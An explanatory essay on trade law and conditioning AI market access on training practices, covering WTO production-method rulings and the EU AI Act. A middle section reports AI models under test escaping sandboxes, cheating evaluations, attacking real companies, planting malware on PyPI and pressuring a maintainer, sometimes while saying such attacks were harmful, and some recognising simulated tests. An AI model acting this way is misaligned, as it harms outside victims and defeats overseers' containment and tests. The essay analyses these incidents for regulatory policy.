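# Making market access for AI models depend on how they were trained: what trade law on production methods allows

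## Trade rules about how a product is made

Governments decide which goods and services foreign firms may sell in their countries. The familiar rules concern the product itself, such as how much lead a toy contains or whether a kettle's wiring is safe. Other rules depend on how the producer made it. The United States has refused shrimp from countries whose trawlers drown sea turtles, and the European Union puts a charge on steel and certain other imports based on the carbon emitted in making them. Trade lawyers call the ways a product is made "process and production methods", or PPMs, and a rule based on them can be called a production-method rule.

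A country worried about careless AI development might want such a rule for AI models. It would grant market access, meaning legal permission to offer the model to local customers, only if the developer had followed adequate safety practices during training. The negotiators of the main trade treaties did not have AI in mind, and the first panels to judge production-method rules under those treaties were hostile to such rules.

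### The product and its making

A government can limit the pesticide residue on imported strawberries. It can also require that the growers gave their pickers water, shade and a legal wage. Spraying and picking both happen on the farm, but an inspector can still measure the residue when the fruit arrives. Testing the fruit cannot reveal the pickers' wages, because strawberries from a farm that treats its pickers well may be physically identical to those from a farm that treats them brutally.

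Spraying fruit is a product-related method because it leaves a trace in the finished product, while the treatment of the pickers is non-product-related because it leaves none. The residue can make consumers in the importing country ill, but the pickers live under another government, which may resent being told how to run its farms. The importer can test the fruit for residue, but to check wages it has to trust documents or send someone to look.

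### What WTO members owe one another

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, administers the agreements that limit trade restrictions. The central agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947. According to the WTO's introductory booklet *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, the name long referred to both the treaty and the makeshift organisation that grew up around it. The WTO replaced the organisation in 1995 and kept the treaty. A newer agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services, and many of a member's obligations under it depend on how much access that member has promised in each sector.

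Article I of GATT requires equal treatment among foreign suppliers. A member that gives one country better terms, say a lower duty on its fruit, must give every other member the same terms at once and without conditions. Countries with little bargaining power therefore get the best terms anyone has negotiated, as the WTO (1996) points out.

Article III requires a member's laws on sale and use to treat imported goods no less favourably than "like" domestic goods. Products are "like", roughly, if they compete closely enough that buyers choose between them. This definition matters because if strawberries from good and bad farms are like products, a law that favours those from good farms may treat foreign fruit worse than its domestic equivalent.

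Under Article XI, members may charge import duties, but with limited exceptions they may not ban or cap imports through quotas, licences or other measures.

Articles III and XI overlap. Suppose a country bans the sale of fruit with too much pesticide residue, whether local or foreign, and customs officers stop such fruit at the port. A note to Article III treats this as a domestic sales law enforced at the border rather than an import ban, and it is lawful as long as it is even-handed. Which article a measure falls under can therefore affect whether it is lawful.

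A measure that breaches any of these duties may still be justified under the general exceptions in Article XX, which list acceptable public purposes. One covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Another covers the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. The country relying on an exception must prove that it applies. The measure must also satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, and disguised restrictions on trade. Article XIV of GATS contains a similar list.

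### The tuna–dolphin panels

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath schools of dolphins. Fishing crews learned to find the dolphins at the surface, chase them, and surround both dolphins and tuna with a purse-seine net, a curtain of netting that a cable draws shut at the bottom. The campaign group Public Citizen, in *Background on the Epic WTO Tuna Dolphin Fight*, puts the number of dolphins killed at six million.

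The United States responded with the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972. By 1990 a permit allowed the American fleet in the region to kill or injure at most 20,500 dolphins a year. The Act also banned imports of purse-seine tuna from the region unless the exporting country's government proved that its rules were comparable to the American ones and that its fleet killed dolphins at no more than 1.25 times the American rate over the same period. After an American court ordered an embargo on Mexican tuna, Mexico complained, and a three-member panel heard the case.

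The GATT panel's decision in *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991) depended on the overlap between Articles III and XI. The United States argued that it was only enforcing its domestic fishing law at the border. The panel replied that the note to Article III covers only measures that apply to the product as such, and that rules about catching dolphins "could not possibly affect tuna as a product". GATT members had already agreed that a country may adjust at its border for taxes on products but not for others, such as payroll taxes. The panel based its reasoning partly on this, because it thought it inconsistent to treat regulations more generously than taxes. It therefore found that the measure was an import ban that breached Article XI. The panel added that the measure would have failed even under Article III, because the United States had to treat Mexican tuna no less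 favorably than American tuna, however many dolphins the Mexican boats killed.

On the exceptions, the panel concluded from the drafting history that the negotiators had been thinking of life and health inside the importing country rather than dolphins on the high seas. It feared that a wider reading would let each country set policies that others could not depart from without losing their trading rights. More narrowly, it found that the United States had not shown that it had tried every other reasonably available option, in particular an international agreement on dolphins. It also objected that the limit for Mexican boats depended on what American boats did in the same period, so the Mexican authorities could never know at a given moment whether their boats complied.

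The panel found no breach in one American measure, a separate law that let sellers use the words "Dolphin Safe" only on tuna that met certain conditions. Tuna without the label could still be freely imported and sold, so any advantage from the label came from shoppers' choices.

The European Economic Community and the Netherlands brought the second case. They objected above all to a further embargo on "intermediary nations", countries that bought tuna from an embargoed fleet and also exported tuna to the United States. In 1994, GATT's second panel again found that import bans breached Article XI. Unlike the first panel, however, it concluded that a policy of protecting dolphins in the Pacific could qualify for the exceptions. It observed that nothing in the exceptions limits them to animals or resources in the importing country, and that one of them, on the products of prison labour, plainly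 concerns things that happen abroad.

The embargoes still failed. They barred all of a country's tuna, whether or not catching it had killed dolphins, so they could help dolphins only if foreign governments changed their policies. The 1994 panel held that measures taken "so as to force other countries to change their policies" were not necessary to protect animals. This objection is separate from the one about tuna "as a product", and it may be the bigger problem for AI.

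Neither report became binding. Under the old GATT, a report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, which gave the losing country a veto. Mexico negotiated with the United States and did not press its case, according to the WTO's plain-language account of the dispute. According to the WTO's database entry on *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna*, American delegates told the GATT Council in October and November 1994 that their government was still studying the second report. The WTO came into being weeks later, and under its new procedures a report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it.

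Commentators still cited the reports for years, sometimes as settled law, as Sifonios and Ziegler (2020) describe in *Tuna – Dolphin Forever?*. The reasoning alarmed environmental groups because it applied to much of environmental law. If a fishing method cannot affect tuna as a product, then a logging method cannot affect timber as a product either. *Making GATT Dolphin-Safe*, a law-review note on the 1991 ruling, argued that the ruling put the validity of many American environmental statutes in question. Another worry was that, without trade measures, a country could free-ride by refusing to help protect a shared resource while still benefiting from other countries' restraint.

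Exporters saw the same reasoning as protectionism. In the second case, Australia told the panel that a wide reading of the exceptions would expose countries' own health and animal policies to pressure from whoever bought their goods. Costa Rica, which sold more than 65 per cent of its tuna exports to the United States, was listed as an intermediary nation. It said the American aim might be praiseworthy but the method was unacceptable, and warned of a new protectionism. A large importer can use a production-method rule to shut out rivals in the name of conservation, and a small exporter can do little in response.

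That fear is reasonable, but the 1991 panel didn't need to condemn every rule about production, because its point about the moving target was enough to reject the embargo. Sifonios and Ziegler call the panel's warning about the collapse of the trading system a significant overstatement, since members have challenged few production-method rules and the exceptions can restrain abuse without a blanket prohibition. WTO judges have since moved away from the two panels' approach, first in the shrimp–turtle rulings and then in a long dispute over a later version of the dolphin label. In 2018 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, upheld that label, even though no tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins could carry it.

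### How a model is trained and how it reaches a customer

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file containing a very large set of numbers called weights, which start as random values. The developer's software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model guesses the next fragment. The software compares the guess with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. People or other programs then score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it.

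A common yardstick for the size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. As a rule of thumb, training needs about six operations for each weight and each fragment of text. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text would need

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The finished model can reach a foreign customer by three routes. In the simplest, the weights stay in the developer's home country, on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The WTO's economists expect trade in digitally delivered services like this to gain most from AI. In the optimistic scenario of the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), AI adds nearly 18 percentage points to the growth of this trade by 2040.

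The developer can instead release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if a later rule requires it.

The model can also enter a country inside a device such as a car, a robot or a phone. Customs officers have a physical good to inspect only in this case, and even then they see the device rather than the model.

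### Why an importer would look at training at all

Regulators can address some harms without rules about how a model was trained. If a finished model produces instructions for making a nerve agent, officials can discover that by testing the model, much as they test fruit for pesticide residue. Such tests examine the product itself, though they may miss things.

Other harms can arise before a model is on sale. An intruder who copies the weights has the whole result of the training run, and can run the model on other computers and train away its safeguards. The people harmed may live in a country where the developer has never sold anything. Regulators could not detect the theft by inspecting the model that the developer later puts on the market, because copying the weights does not change the original.

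Testing can also be dangerous. Developers have to let unfinished models write and run code or operate other software to learn how well the models do these things. If the test environment has a gap, a model can get out and damage other people's systems months before release. The same can happen when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research.

Closing a market undoes none of this. It can only give developers who want future sales a reason to take more care. The 1994 panel objected to trade measures that achieve their purpose only if somebody abroad behaves differently, and that objection applies here too. But the importer has two answers that the United States lacked. It can judge each developer by that developer's own conduct, whereas the embargoes barred a whole country's catch, and a stolen or runaway model could harm people in the importing country itself.

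### The example rule

Arguments about "adequate safety practices" go nowhere until someone writes the practices down. The following rule is invented, and its short name is the example rule:

> No general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may be offered unless its developer shows that it has (a) tested the model for dangerous capabilities during training, (b) protected the weights against theft and (c) overseen the model's use inside the company before release.

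"General-purpose model" is the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under (a), a developer might periodically check whether the partly trained model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Under (b), it would limit and record who can access the weights. Under (c), it would track what its staff let the model do and give someone the authority to stop it.

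Most of these requirements are more like the pickers' wages than the pesticide. Securing the weights doesn't change them, and neither does carefully supervising the staff who use them. Requirement (a) is harder to classify. Testing alone doesn't change the model, but a developer who finds something alarming and retrains will end up with different weights. Still, two developers could in principle produce identical weights, one having met all three requirements and the other none, and the example rule would admit only the first developer's model.

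The example rule is drafted differently from the American tuna law, which regulated fishing rather than the sale of tuna. The rule sets a condition on offering a model and binds local and foreign developers alike, so its defenders could present it as an ordinary domestic sales law under Article III, at least where the model comes inside a device and GATT applies. The 1991 panel would have rejected that argument, because locks and supervision do not affect the model as a product. Sifonios and Ziegler explain that the Appellate Body has taken a more economic view, in which Article III covers a production-method rule to the extent that the rule can affect sales within the country. The importer would then have to address whether a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one are "like products" when they compete for the same customers.

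## Choosing which training practices to require

The example rule names three practices, but it could have named others. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it for dangerous capabilities, seal off the computers where those tests run, guard the weights, supervise how its own staff use the model, and report accidents. A government can also require a licence before a large training run begins. These practices prevent different harms to different people, and only some of them leave a trace in the finished model, as pesticide leaves a residue on fruit.

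### Data filtering and capability tests

The text that developers gather for training includes material that would help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent. Filtering it out changes the model's weights, and the model should then know less about those subjects. Any harm comes after release, when a customer misuses the model, and the victims may well live in the importing country.

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals but would have to teach it the knowledge that was filtered out, which some will manage to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in October 2026 that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on new data) (*Updates on AISI's work*).

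An inspector can question the finished model about pathogens. Poor answers suggest that the model lacks the knowledge or doesn't reveal it, but they don't prove that anyone filtered the training data. An importer worried about misuse cares whether the model has the knowledge, rather than whether the data was filtered.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, defines capability tests as procedures for finding out whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for example by helping to develop weapons or cyberattacks. A test prevents nothing by itself, so its benefit depends on what the developer does with a bad result. When METR, an independent evaluator, first compared companies' safety policies in 2024, every one used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions. Twelve companies had published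 safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Officials in the importing country can repeat a capability test on the finished model, but they can't tell from the model whether the developer ran the same test halfway through training. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call such facts "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot observe and can learn about only from inside information. Their examples include a system's security and how extensively its developer tested it.

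### Tests that reached real systems

Capture-the-flag exercises are a common test of a model's hacking skills. The model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on their own evaluation.

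The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents the company found, all in exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

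Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the attacks.

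In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed until August. It concluded that none of the four would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic had at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it now partly blamed the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

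UK AISI had a similar failure, described in its *Incident Report*. Its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

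AISI had built no live monitoring for the exercise. Its security team noticed the unsanctioned actions only three days after they began, when data started leaving through an anonymity network. The institute then paused its riskiest tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, as described in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

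The known damage was modest, and the permissive settings at AISI helped cause the trouble. Still, testing harmed outsiders without any customer misusing a product. Anyone anywhere can install a package from PyPI, so the victims could include firms in a country where the developer sells nothing. The missing practice was containment, backed by live monitoring. Anthropic found that the filters on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An importer examining that product would have seen working filters and no sign of the lapse in containment during testing.

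Requirement (a) of the example rule calls for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the rule does not mention containment, even though the models broke into real systems during tests of this kind. Requirement (c) might cover containment, since testing is one way to use a model inside the company. But it is not clear that requirement (c) would apply to a contractor such as Irregular, and even less clear for a government institute.

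### What a finished model shows about its safety training

Safety training is meant to make a model behave well even when containment fails. It changes the weights, so it counts as product-related. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) surveys five safeguards and places only data filtering and post-training at the level of the model itself. Post-training is the later stage of training, which includes safety training. Monitoring and access control apply when people use the model, and pre-deployment tests inform the decision to release it.

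Inferring the safety training from the model is harder than this sorting suggests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the attack on the open-source project in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

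With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the researchers tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

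An inspector who relied on interviewing the model would therefore have got reassuring answers. A realistic simulation is a better check, but some models recognise simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised them too often for the team to trust the results.

Even knowing the training data may not be enough to explain a model's bad behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that extra alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, reduced the biased reasoning behind such behaviour. But it searched its training records and could not identify a definitive cause. An importer with access only to the finished model can measure some bad behaviour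 but is unlikely to work out which training step the developer skipped.

### Security, supervision, reports and licences

The remaining practices do not change the model's weights. Securing the weights prevents theft, which could harm people in any country. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for securing first the models that companies use internally, because these probably include the most capable models, as well as versions that lack safeguards or that developers deliberately trained to be dangerous. An importer that examined only the model on sale would not see these internal models.

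Supervising internal use protects the company and anyone its systems can reach. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its model Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. A short check at the start would have missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only afterwards, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

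Incident reporting may protect later victims, though it comes too late for the first. Events in July 2026 provide unusually direct evidence of this. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin a search two days later, and within another day Anthropic had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. Two of the victims had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Licensing would let a government stop a dangerous training run before it starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. A licence makes that restraint compulsory, but a foreign developer can present one only if some government issues it. The importing country would have to license training abroad itself or press the developer's home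 government to do so, and applying that pressure comes close to what the 1994 tuna panel condemned.

A country with few large developers of its own may be tempted to require these practices anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including weak controls on training, containment and internal use, and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee also observes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models.

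### Sorting the practices

| Type of method | Practice | Harm it helps prevent | Where the harm falls | What the finished model shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-related | Data filtering | Misuse by customers or downloaders | Wherever people can use the model, including the importing country | Missing knowledge, though not its cause |
| Product-related | Safety training | Harmful answers and actions | Wherever people use the model, and outside systems it can reach | Behaviour under test, which may mislead |
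| Non-product-related | Capability tests | Use or release of a model whose dangers nobody has measured | Inside the company first, then anywhere | The model's abilities, but not whether the developer tested for them |
| Non-product-related | Containment of tests | Attacks on outside systems during testing | Anywhere on the internet | Nothing |
| Non-product-related | Security of weights | Theft and uncontrolled copies | Anywhere | Nothing |
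| Non-product-related | Oversight of internal use | Damage by a model that staff are already using | The company and any system it can reach | Nothing |
| Non-product-related | Incident reporting | Repeated accidents | Future victims, often of other developers | Nothing |
| Non-product-related | Licensing of large runs | Training that should not have begun | Anywhere | Nothing |

An importing country can most easily defend requirements to filter data or train for safety, because both affect the product its citizens will use. However, it needs these requirements least, because if officials can reliably test for a dangerous ability, they can exclude the models that have it and let developers decide how to fix them. Rules about training are more useful when tests are unreliable, as they are with models that recognise when a test is simulated, and most useful when the harm happens before there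 is a finished product to test. Containment, security and supervision address that early harm, but a panel would find that they have no effect on the product.

A trade rule limited to product-related requirements, which cover only what inspectors can find in the model, would mostly fail to address the threat that AI development could pose to human survival. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) criticizes existing rules for neglecting this threat while dealing piecemeal with matters such as consumer safety and privacy.

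### Outcomes and prescribed methods

The drafter can require developers to achieve a specified outcome or to follow a specified method. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers technical regulations for products, requires members to prefer performance requirements to design requirements wherever appropriate. A similar distinction mattered in the shrimp–turtle rulings.

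Prescribed methods are easier to check, but they become outdated. Cihon and colleagues warn that rigid lists of actions keep firms from finding better solutions, and give the example of a mandatory dataset that is outdated once better ones appear. AI still has few settled methods to prescribe. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and the institute is still working with developers on practices that might later inform formal standards. A drafter who wrote a method into law today would probably copy what familiar companies already do. If those companies were domestic, foreign rivals would have good reason to suspect protectionism.

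An outcome requirement can also be badly drafted. "As safe as the best domestic developer" would repeat the flaw that the 1991 panel found in the dolphin rule, because foreign developers could not know in advance what standard they had to meet. An outcome requirement is product-related only if the outcome is a property of the model.

Requirement (a) would gain most from rewording. "The model must not give substantial help in making a nerve agent" is a limit on the product, and officials can test for it. But it does not cover unfinished versions, which may be dangerous months before the model is finished. A fixed list of tests at fixed points in training would cover them, but it would exclude a developer with different and better tests. The drafter could instead require the developer to establish whether the model has crossed a stated capability threshold before giving it wider access to tools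 or the internet. This would still be a rule about conduct, but the developer could choose the test. The same sentence could also require containment as an outcome. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) already states such an outcome, that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

For (b), a legal test based on outcomes, requiring that nobody steal the weights, would work poorly because some thefts would go unnoticed and the rest would be discovered too late. A list of approved locks and software is easy to check but soon out of date. A better rule would require protection that withstands a defined class of attacker, such as a well-funded criminal gang, and let developers prove it by hiring people to attempt a break-in. None of these versions is product-related. Adding protection against tampering would bring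 the requirement closer to being so, since an intruder who alters the weights or the training data changes the model that customers receive.

For (c), a prescribed method might look like the one in a LessWrong post. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a short fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, then wait a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, before using that version for anything except safety testing. An auditor could check compliance from a calendar and the fingerprint, which makes the method attractive to an importer with few inspectors. A rule based on outcomes might instead require that staff can detect and stop harmful actions by an unreleased model before they affect anyone outside the company. Proving that would require access to the company's logs and monitoring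 systems, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists among the technical information an auditor might need. A foreign developer with excellent live monitoring but no waiting period would fail the prescribed-method rule and pass the outcome rule.

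## Laws that already reach training abroad

Laws similar to the example rule already exist. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies to any firm that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the firm is based and wherever it trained the model. China sets conditions on the training data for chatbots available to its public. Their aims differ, and neither has a rule identical to the example, but both already ask foreign developers for information that can't be learned by examining the finished model.

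### Duties for every general-purpose model

The AI Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. It must document the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

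These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office issued a template for the public summary the month before, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025). In the template, providers describe each type of source, including which web domains they scraped most heavily. They also describe how they removed illegal content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

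Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most capable. The copyright policy and the training summary are compulsory for all providers. Under Article 54, most providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have a local contact.

Article 53 mostly requires disclosure. A provider has to describe its tests, but the article doesn't require it to run any particular test or act on a bad result. It is still a mild production-method rule, because a provider that kept no records of its training would be breaking the law however good its model was.

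### Extra duties above the threshold

Stricter obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's guidance, *General FAQ*, a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it belongs there. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

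The 200-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation needed 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it would just exceed the threshold. Its provider could still argue that it lacks the dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The example rule uses the same number as a fixed cut-off and allows neither exception. A fixed cut-off is easier to apply, but it will miss dangerous models that later developers train with less computing.

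Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Developers book their chips long in advance, so a provider training a model abroad will often know before training ends that it will meet the threshold.

Article 55 of the Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development. The provider must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

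The Act, which is already in force, therefore has requirements similar to (a) and (b) of the example rule, on dangerous capabilities and theft, but none similar to (c), on use inside the company. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a provider's own model counts as on the market once the provider builds it into a product. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps a company's researchers could fit that exception.

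The articles are brief, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise lighter tests at chosen points during development as well as full evaluations, and they must specify which attackers their security is meant to withstand. That is close to the outcome-based wording suggested earlier for requirement (b).

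The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A signatory has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This partly answers the worry about prescribed methods, because a foreign developer with a better technique can try to prove it. But the Commission has considerable discretion over what counts as adequate, and a developer that wants to avoid disputes with it will sign.

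### Copyright and recital 106

The problem of territory is sharpest for the copyright duty. Since 2019, EU law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A newspaper might opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

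Suppose a developer copies that newspaper's archive in a country where no opt-out applies, trains a model there, and sells access in Paris. The European Commission's *Recital 106* states that the copyright duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" of training take place. Its stated reason is fair competition, since no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

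João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, disputes that recital 106 can achieve this. In a November 2024 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, he first points out that recitals explain a law's purpose, and that the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create rights or duties. In his view, recital 106 adds a rule about foreign training that Article 53 does not contain.

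His other objection is that copyright is territorial. The law of the place where somebody copies a work decides whether the copying is lawful. If all the copying happened outside the EU, EU copyright law never applied to it, and selling the trained model in the EU later does not involve copying the works for training again. The provider would then be punished for not complying with EU copyright law, even though it had obeyed the only copyright law that governed its conduct. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) calls the territorial reach of these provisions one of their most prominent issues.

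Quintais acknowledges that other scholars read the duty more broadly. Abbamonte calls it a "market entry requirement", which follows from the Act applying to everyone who places a model on the EU market. Rosati argues that copying essential to training a model offered in the EU is part of a process connected with the EU. Peukert proposes a compromise in which the duty depends on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright rules already lead to roughly that result.

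Quintais has the stronger argument about infringement. A European novelist probably cannot sue in Paris over copying done entirely in Texas, whatever a recital says. But a condition of sale can apply even if the foreign copying was not an infringement. An importing country can refuse strawberries from farms that underpay their pickers without claiming that its own minimum wage applied on those farms. Quintais concedes that if the recital's rule were binding, breaking it would still violate the AI Act. The remaining weakness is that the EU put the words about foreign training in a recital. A drafter of the example rule can avoid this by putting them in the rule itself.

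He also finds a loophole that would be harder to close with better drafting. Many developers train on collections that other organisations have assembled, such as Common Crawl's copies of web pages. Those organisations may not be providers of general-purpose models, in which case Article 53 does not bind them, and a developer may struggle to honour opt-outs that the collector ignored. His preferred solution is "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which developers agree through the Code to respect EU copyright standards wherever they train. Under the draft Code he examined, developers would also check their suppliers' data before signing a contract.

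On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution on copyright and generative AI that goes further, calling for a presumption of infringement against providers that fail their transparency duties. Ordinarily a rightsholder has to prove that a developer copied a work, even though the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under a presumption, a developer that kept its sources secret would have to disprove the copying. The resolution is not binding, but it puts political pressure on the Commission, which would have to propose a law before anything changed for providers.

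The same reasoning applies to safety practices that leave no trace in a model. Under the example rule, the developer must "show" that it met the three requirements, so failing to provide evidence counts against it from the start.

### Models that never go on sale

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, so on this reading a provider could breach the Act in a foreign data centre months before it had a product to sell.

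The text of the Act makes that hard to apply to some models. Its definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced beside recital 106 in *AI Act Documents*) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as "product legislation", centred on when something enters the market.

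For a model that goes on sale, the two positions differ little in practice. Once the provider offers the model, the Commission can examine how it was trained, and a provider that ignored its duties during training will have little evidence of compliance. The difference matters more for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased internal research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Article 55 never applied to that model if the article begins to apply only when a model reaches the market.

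The example rule has the same gap, because it covers only the model being sold. A company could keep its most dangerous model for its own researchers, supervise it badly, and sell a smaller one with a clean record. The drafter could close the gap by making the sale of any covered model depend on how the developer handles every model it trains above the threshold. The rule would then cover the conduct that caused the damage in July, but it would also weaken the connection between the condition and the product being sold, which a trade lawyer for the exporting country could object to.

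### The Commission's powers

In the first year these duties applied, the Commission could not enforce them against providers. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is abroad.

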